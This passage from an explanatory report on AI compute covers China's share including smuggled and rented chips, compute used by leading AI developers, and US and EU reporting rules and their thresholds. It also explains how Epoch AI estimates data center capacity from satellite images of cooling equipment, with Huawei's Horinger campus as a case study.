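China's share of about 5% excludes chips smuggled into the country. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought in 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025. Its median estimate for Nvidia chips that China has bought legally since 2022 is 400,000 H100-equivalents, so smugglers may have supplied more Nvidia compute than legal sellers did. The world total already includes the smuggled chips under other owners, and counting them as China's would raise its share to between 6.5% and 13%.

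A newer estimate falls somewhere between the middle of Epoch AI's range and just above its top. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) reported in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. If that figure means power for computing equipment, it equals about 1 million H100s, or about 1.8 million H100-equivalents if the chips were all newer B200s. The figure may also include chips that arrived in 2026.

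The 5% figure excludes rented chips as well. Export controls long restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but allowed Chinese companies to use the same chips in data centers abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count everything that Chinese companies could use:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
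| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of Epoch AI's worldwide estimate. It includes roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese chip makers other than Huawei, such as Alibaba and Cambricon, which Epoch AI does not track.

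Remote access is the largest and least certain item. ChinaTalk started with known projects, mainly in Southeast Asia, then applied a multiplier to account for those it had not found. A second ChinaTalk article, by Nick Corvino, estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors compared notes only after finishing, but Corvino acknowledged a good deal of guesswork, so the close match is only modest evidence that the figure is right.

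H100-equivalents also don't fully capture how useful a chip is. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But its fast memory makes it arguably better than an H100 at running finished models, so that figure may understate what China can do with those chips. H100-equivalents probably overstate what Chinese-made chips can do, since their software is less mature and they may not reach their advertised speeds.

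The distance between Chinese engineers and the foreign chips matters little for large training runs, because the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data center. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use the chips for such runs, citing delays in sending data between countries. Legal limits on sending Chinese users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

A cluster in Johor, Malaysia, shows how much the method matters. Oracle owns the chips, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses them. Under the paper's method, which counts by location, the cluster counts as Malaysian. Epoch AI's ownership data assign it to Oracle, and ChinaTalk counts it as Chinese compute.

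The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese companies were renting remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and would be renting 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The institute put China's total compute, including smuggled and rented chips, at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027. Rented chips would therefore grow from about 22% of the total to 32%.

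A new US rule may prevent much of that growth. By August 2026 a US agency was studying how Chinese firms legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. On November 19 the Commerce Department issued the rule, which treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export. Companies have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a license or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The Institute for Progress published its forecast before the rule, so its figure for 2027 may now be too high.

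### Who uses the chips?

American AI developers also rent many of the chips they use. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic has rented mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so neither developer appears as a major owner in its ownership data.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, for research, training and serving customers:

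| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI is among the better supported because the company has disclosed its total power capacity, which was about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are wide because their parent companies do not say how they divide their chips. DeepMind used roughly a third of Google's compute, and the rest went to cloud customers and Google's other products, such as search and advertising.

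Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 30% of the world total. OpenAI alone probably used more than the roughly 1 million that Chinese companies owned through official channels.

Estimates of the American lead still vary widely. ChinaTalk's total implies a ratio of about 6 to 1 if American companies could use all the compute that China did not. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put the lead at 9 to 1. The Institute for Progress estimated a lead of about 16 to 1 in compute for training AI, but found that the best Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind the best American ones. It attributed China's progress partly to distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

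## What can governments do with this kind of data?

Pilz and colleagues say that as AI supercomputers shift to private ownership, academic researchers lose access to the largest systems and governments know less about how AI is developing.

The paper cites a 2024 study by Besiroglu and colleagues, who found that academic institutions' share of large machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. Academic researchers can still rent chips from cloud companies, but renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, can cost too much for a university. They then have to work with smaller models, so fewer independent researchers can examine the largest ones. The dataset can't show how serious this problem is, because knowing who owns a system tells us little about what a university would pay to use it.

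Companies tend to publish less about their research than universities do, so officials may be slow to notice what new models can do. They may not know how much compute their own country has. The paper suggests that governments could require companies to report the performance of their largest systems and their total infrastructure. Governments could also gather intelligence on other countries' compute, which might help them check whether those countries comply with any future AI agreement.

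### Testing a reporting rule

A reporting rule would be fairly easy to run because a few companies own most of the compute, and most of them are American. When the US Commerce Department proposed such a rule in the Federal Register (2024), it expected zero to 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. It estimated the total paperwork at 5,000 hours a year, which is very little for companies that spend billions of dollars on chips.

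The proposal came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. It defined such a cluster as machines in a single data center, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

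The order did not specify a precision. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit and 1.98 × 10¹⁵ at 8-bit, so the threshold is about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit or 50,500 at 8-bit:

| System | Multiple of the threshold, 16-bit | Multiple of the threshold, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's cluster of 24,576 H100s, June 2024 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Any cluster of 100,000 H100s | 0.99 | 1.98 |
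| Colossus, March 2025 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Colossus 2, November 30, 2026 | about 15 | 29 |

Nvidia's headline figure for 8-bit speed assumes "sparsity," a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, which doubles the figure. The order did not exclude sparsity, so as few as 25,000 H100s could have met the threshold. Commerce's proposal excluded it but still did not specify the numerical precision.

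No system in the dataset was close to the threshold when Biden signed the order. Frontier, the most powerful at the time, had about a seventh of the required performance at 16-bit precision. By March 2025, the American systems in the dataset had a combined 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Colossus accounted for 2.0 × 10²⁰ of that, so at most seven other American systems could have reached the threshold at 16-bit. All the EU systems combined had a little over half the required performance.

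The same threshold would cover far more clusters now. With Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, a site needs about 43 MW of IT power to reach it at 8-bit precision. The world's AI compute at the end of 2025, about 20 million H100-equivalents, would have been enough for almost 400 clusters of that size. The order told Commerce to update the threshold as needed. A similar rule could be clearer about precision, but it would still need regular updates. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) criticized the use of computing thresholds.

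Cloud rental is a bigger problem for a rule about clusters. A cluster's owner has to report it, so a report from Oracle or Microsoft would show the government where the chips are but not which AI developer is using them. The order partly dealt with this by also covering any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whoever owned the chips. This second threshold could also catch training on smaller clusters. Meta's cluster was well below the threshold for clusters, but at 40% of its theoretical 16-bit speed, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months.

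Foreign customers are harder to track. The order directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. In its study of Chinese compute, ChinaTalk argued that the US government can't know how China is using chips without such checks on customers' identities.

A company could also avoid a rule about single data centers by dividing a training run among several sites, though for now few companies link campuses to do this. Commerce dropped the "single datacenter" wording from its proposal and raised the minimum connection speed to 300 gigabits per second. Two linked campuses might then have counted as one cluster, but only if their link was "data center networking," which the proposal did not define. Pilz and colleagues expected training across sites to make a company's total compute a more useful measure than its largest system.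 A rule that required companies to report their total compute would avoid the problem of divided training runs.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025. By then, Commerce had collected some information through a mandatory survey that it sent in January 2024 to companies it believed were developing the most capable models. It had not yet finalized the rule on quarterly reports. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), the department's spring 2025 agenda still listed the rule at the final stage. No final rule appears to have followed.

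The United States therefore seems to have no general requirement to report large AI clusters. Its narrower rules mostly concern exports. An interim rule from January 2025 introduced reporting on certain higher-risk customers in the chip supply chain. The AI Diffusion Rule, from the same month, set license and reporting requirements for chip exports, but the Commerce Department decided not to enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the rule remains legally in effect and advises exporters to keep checking their transactions against it.

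Commerce also drafted a rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country, which would have given the government a record of where most exported chips went. The department withdrew the draft in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The November 2026 rule on remote access may give the government some information about foreign users, since cloud companies will have to apply for licenses to serve them.

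The EU requires more reporting, but none of it covers AI chips. Under the AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations. A separate directive on energy efficiency requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use and related figures every year. Officials could use those figures to find large sites, but they would still have to estimate how many AI chips each contains.

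### How to measure a data center from outside

Companies leave a good deal of evidence of their compute even where they don't have to report it. They need permits to build, and their diesel generators usually need an air quality permit, which often lists their number and capacity. Epoch AI combines these documents with satellite images, company statements and news reports to estimate the size of AI data centers. It started with some sites from the older dataset, including OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.

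In satellite images, an AI data center looks much like a warehouse except for the equipment around it. Analysts look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling equipment matters most, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI used specifications for hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and the number of fans. The calculation then has two steps:

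IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The other overheads allow for the power used by everything in the servers and other computing equipment except the AI chips. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it infers them from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

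The method can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers and estimated their capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. In less direct comparisons, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same reference data, so estimates for new sites may have larger errors.

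Misidentifying cooling equipment can make a power estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, so its first estimate was 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Heim and Pilz, who co-wrote "Trends in AI Supercomputers," argued in late 2024 that satellite images would be of limited use for tracking compute, since they reveal little about the number and type of chips or their power use. The Federation of American Scientists agreed that images can't show what is inside a building, but found them useful for checking what companies say about construction. In April 2025 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structure of its site in Ajman was complete. An image from earlier that month showed that the foundations were still unfinished, and the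 steel was only nearing completion in August.

Aerial photographs also revealed 35 gas turbines at Colossus in April 2025, when xAI had permits for 15. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. An image from October showed 12.

### Huawei's Horinger site

The method matters most in countries where companies disclose little. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies it to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China.

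The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. The other two zones had four apparently complete buildings, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

Three of the four buildings were operating. In some images, the fans on the cooling towers had colored "ghosts," which indicated that the blades were moving. Another image showed what looked like water vapor above a tower. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the fourth building will open around December 22, 2026, partly because a local government announced in September that the building had completed a step toward opening.

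Epoch AI multiplied the cooling-based capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding development zone, to get 170 MW for the three operating buildings. That share may not apply to Huawei's own buildings. If all the racks were full, the site would have about a third more compute.

Finally, Cottier and Bye estimated which chips Huawei had installed. They assumed that chips were in use four months after sale, and estimated that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the 8-bit performance of an H100, so the total comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

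| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2, November 30 | Horinger as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 1,246 MW | 14% |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,475,000 | 5.5% |
| H100-equivalents per MW | about 480 | about 1,180 | 40% |

Cottier and Bye put Horinger at about 7% of Colossus 2, but they published before Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 at the end of November. With either estimate, comparing the sites by power alone would make Horinger look more than twice as large relative to Colossus 2 as it is. An analyst has to know which chips a site uses as well as how much electricity it can supply to them.

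### What the images miss

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. That is much higher coverage than the older dataset's 10–20%, but the database could still be missing more than half of the total.

Many of the missing sites are probably small. Epoch AI says data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. They attract less news coverage and are harder to recognize from above. With the newest chips, a site under 50 MW would reach the 2023 reporting threshold, measured at 8-bit precision. A reporting rule could therefore reveal many clusters that outsiders are likely to miss.

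Some large buildings are hard to measure too. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet a single center can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power. Images also don't show who is renting a site, and contracts between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret.

Coverage of China is especially thin. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cited a Chinese research institute's count of more than 250 AI data centers built or announced by mid-2024, and itself identified more than 750 exaFLOP/s (7.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s) of planned capacity. If both figures cover roughly the same sites, the average would be about 3 exaFLOP/s per site, or some 3,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI has searched China's main data center regions and found only two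 sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but because it was looking for the largest sites, its search provides little evidence about the hundreds of small ones.

Trade records can fill part of this gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses customs and production data to estimate how AI chips are distributed among countries. This method doesn't require finding the buildings that house the chips, but smugglers have an incentive to keep their chips out of customs records.

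### Could this data verify an agreement?

The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images as one of several tools for verifying future agreements on AI. It points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has its own team of image analysts for nuclear inspections.

How well this would work depends on what countries agree to limit. A ban on new sites above 1 GW would be fairly easy to check, because construction on that scale takes many months and is hard to hide. A limit on the compute at each site would be harder to check. The estimate for Horinger ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so outsiders could not be sure whether the site exceeded the American threshold of 50,500. A limit on a country's total compute would be harder still to check, because the estimate would also have to include undiscovered sites.

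Satellite images mostly can't show whether countries are complying with limits on how they use their chips. Moving fans and water vapor can show that a building is operating, but not whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to run existing models for customers. Thermal images might give a better idea of how heavily a site is being used. SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can detect heat at a resolution of 3.5 meters, but researchers haven't yet established how well it works for data centers.

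Mandatory reports and satellite images would be more useful together. If a country declared its sites and chips, others could compare the declared power with the visible cooling equipment. A large mismatch would give them a reason to ask for an inspection.

### Does publishing the data make owners more secretive?

Pilz and colleagues anonymized the Chinese entries because of this risk. Chinese owners had reason to be cautious, since the US had already sanctioned the supercomputer maker Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centers.

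But the evidence that publication causes secrecy is limited. The number of Chinese systems added to the dataset fell in 2021 and 2022, then rose in 2024. Both changes happened before Epoch AI released the data, and fear of sanctions could explain the fall. More than a year after the release, Cottier and Bye could still use Huawei's documents to study Horinger, and Epoch AI named the site publicly.

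The risk also depends on the source. An owner can delete a web page within minutes but can't remove a cooling tower from a satellite image. Future sites could have less visible cooling, although that would be harder for the largest ones. It therefore makes sense to protect written sources that owners can easily delete, while publishing estimates that come mainly from images.

Open estimates are also available to everyone, while the reports governments collect from companies are often confidential. The Commerce Department promised to keep companies' answers secret under its proposed rule. Officials would have had better data, but researchers, local residents and other governments would not have had access to it.

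### Who has used Epoch AI's data?

The clearest official use is in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. The department cited *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, an Epoch AI article from April 2024, when it said the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use." That comparison supported its conclusion that the rule would affect only a few large companies.

Biden's order had set the threshold about five months before the article appeared, so the citation doesn't show that Epoch AI influenced the threshold. The citation also concerned Epoch AI's data on models, because Epoch AI had not yet released the supercomputer dataset.

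Policy researchers have used the later work more directly. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's definition of H100-equivalents in its count of Chinese compute, which it wrote partly for policymakers. The Federation of American Scientists based its study of Colossus on Epoch AI's annotated images, which the study's author had helped make. In both cases analysts used the data to advise governments, but neither case shows that a government changed a decision because of it.
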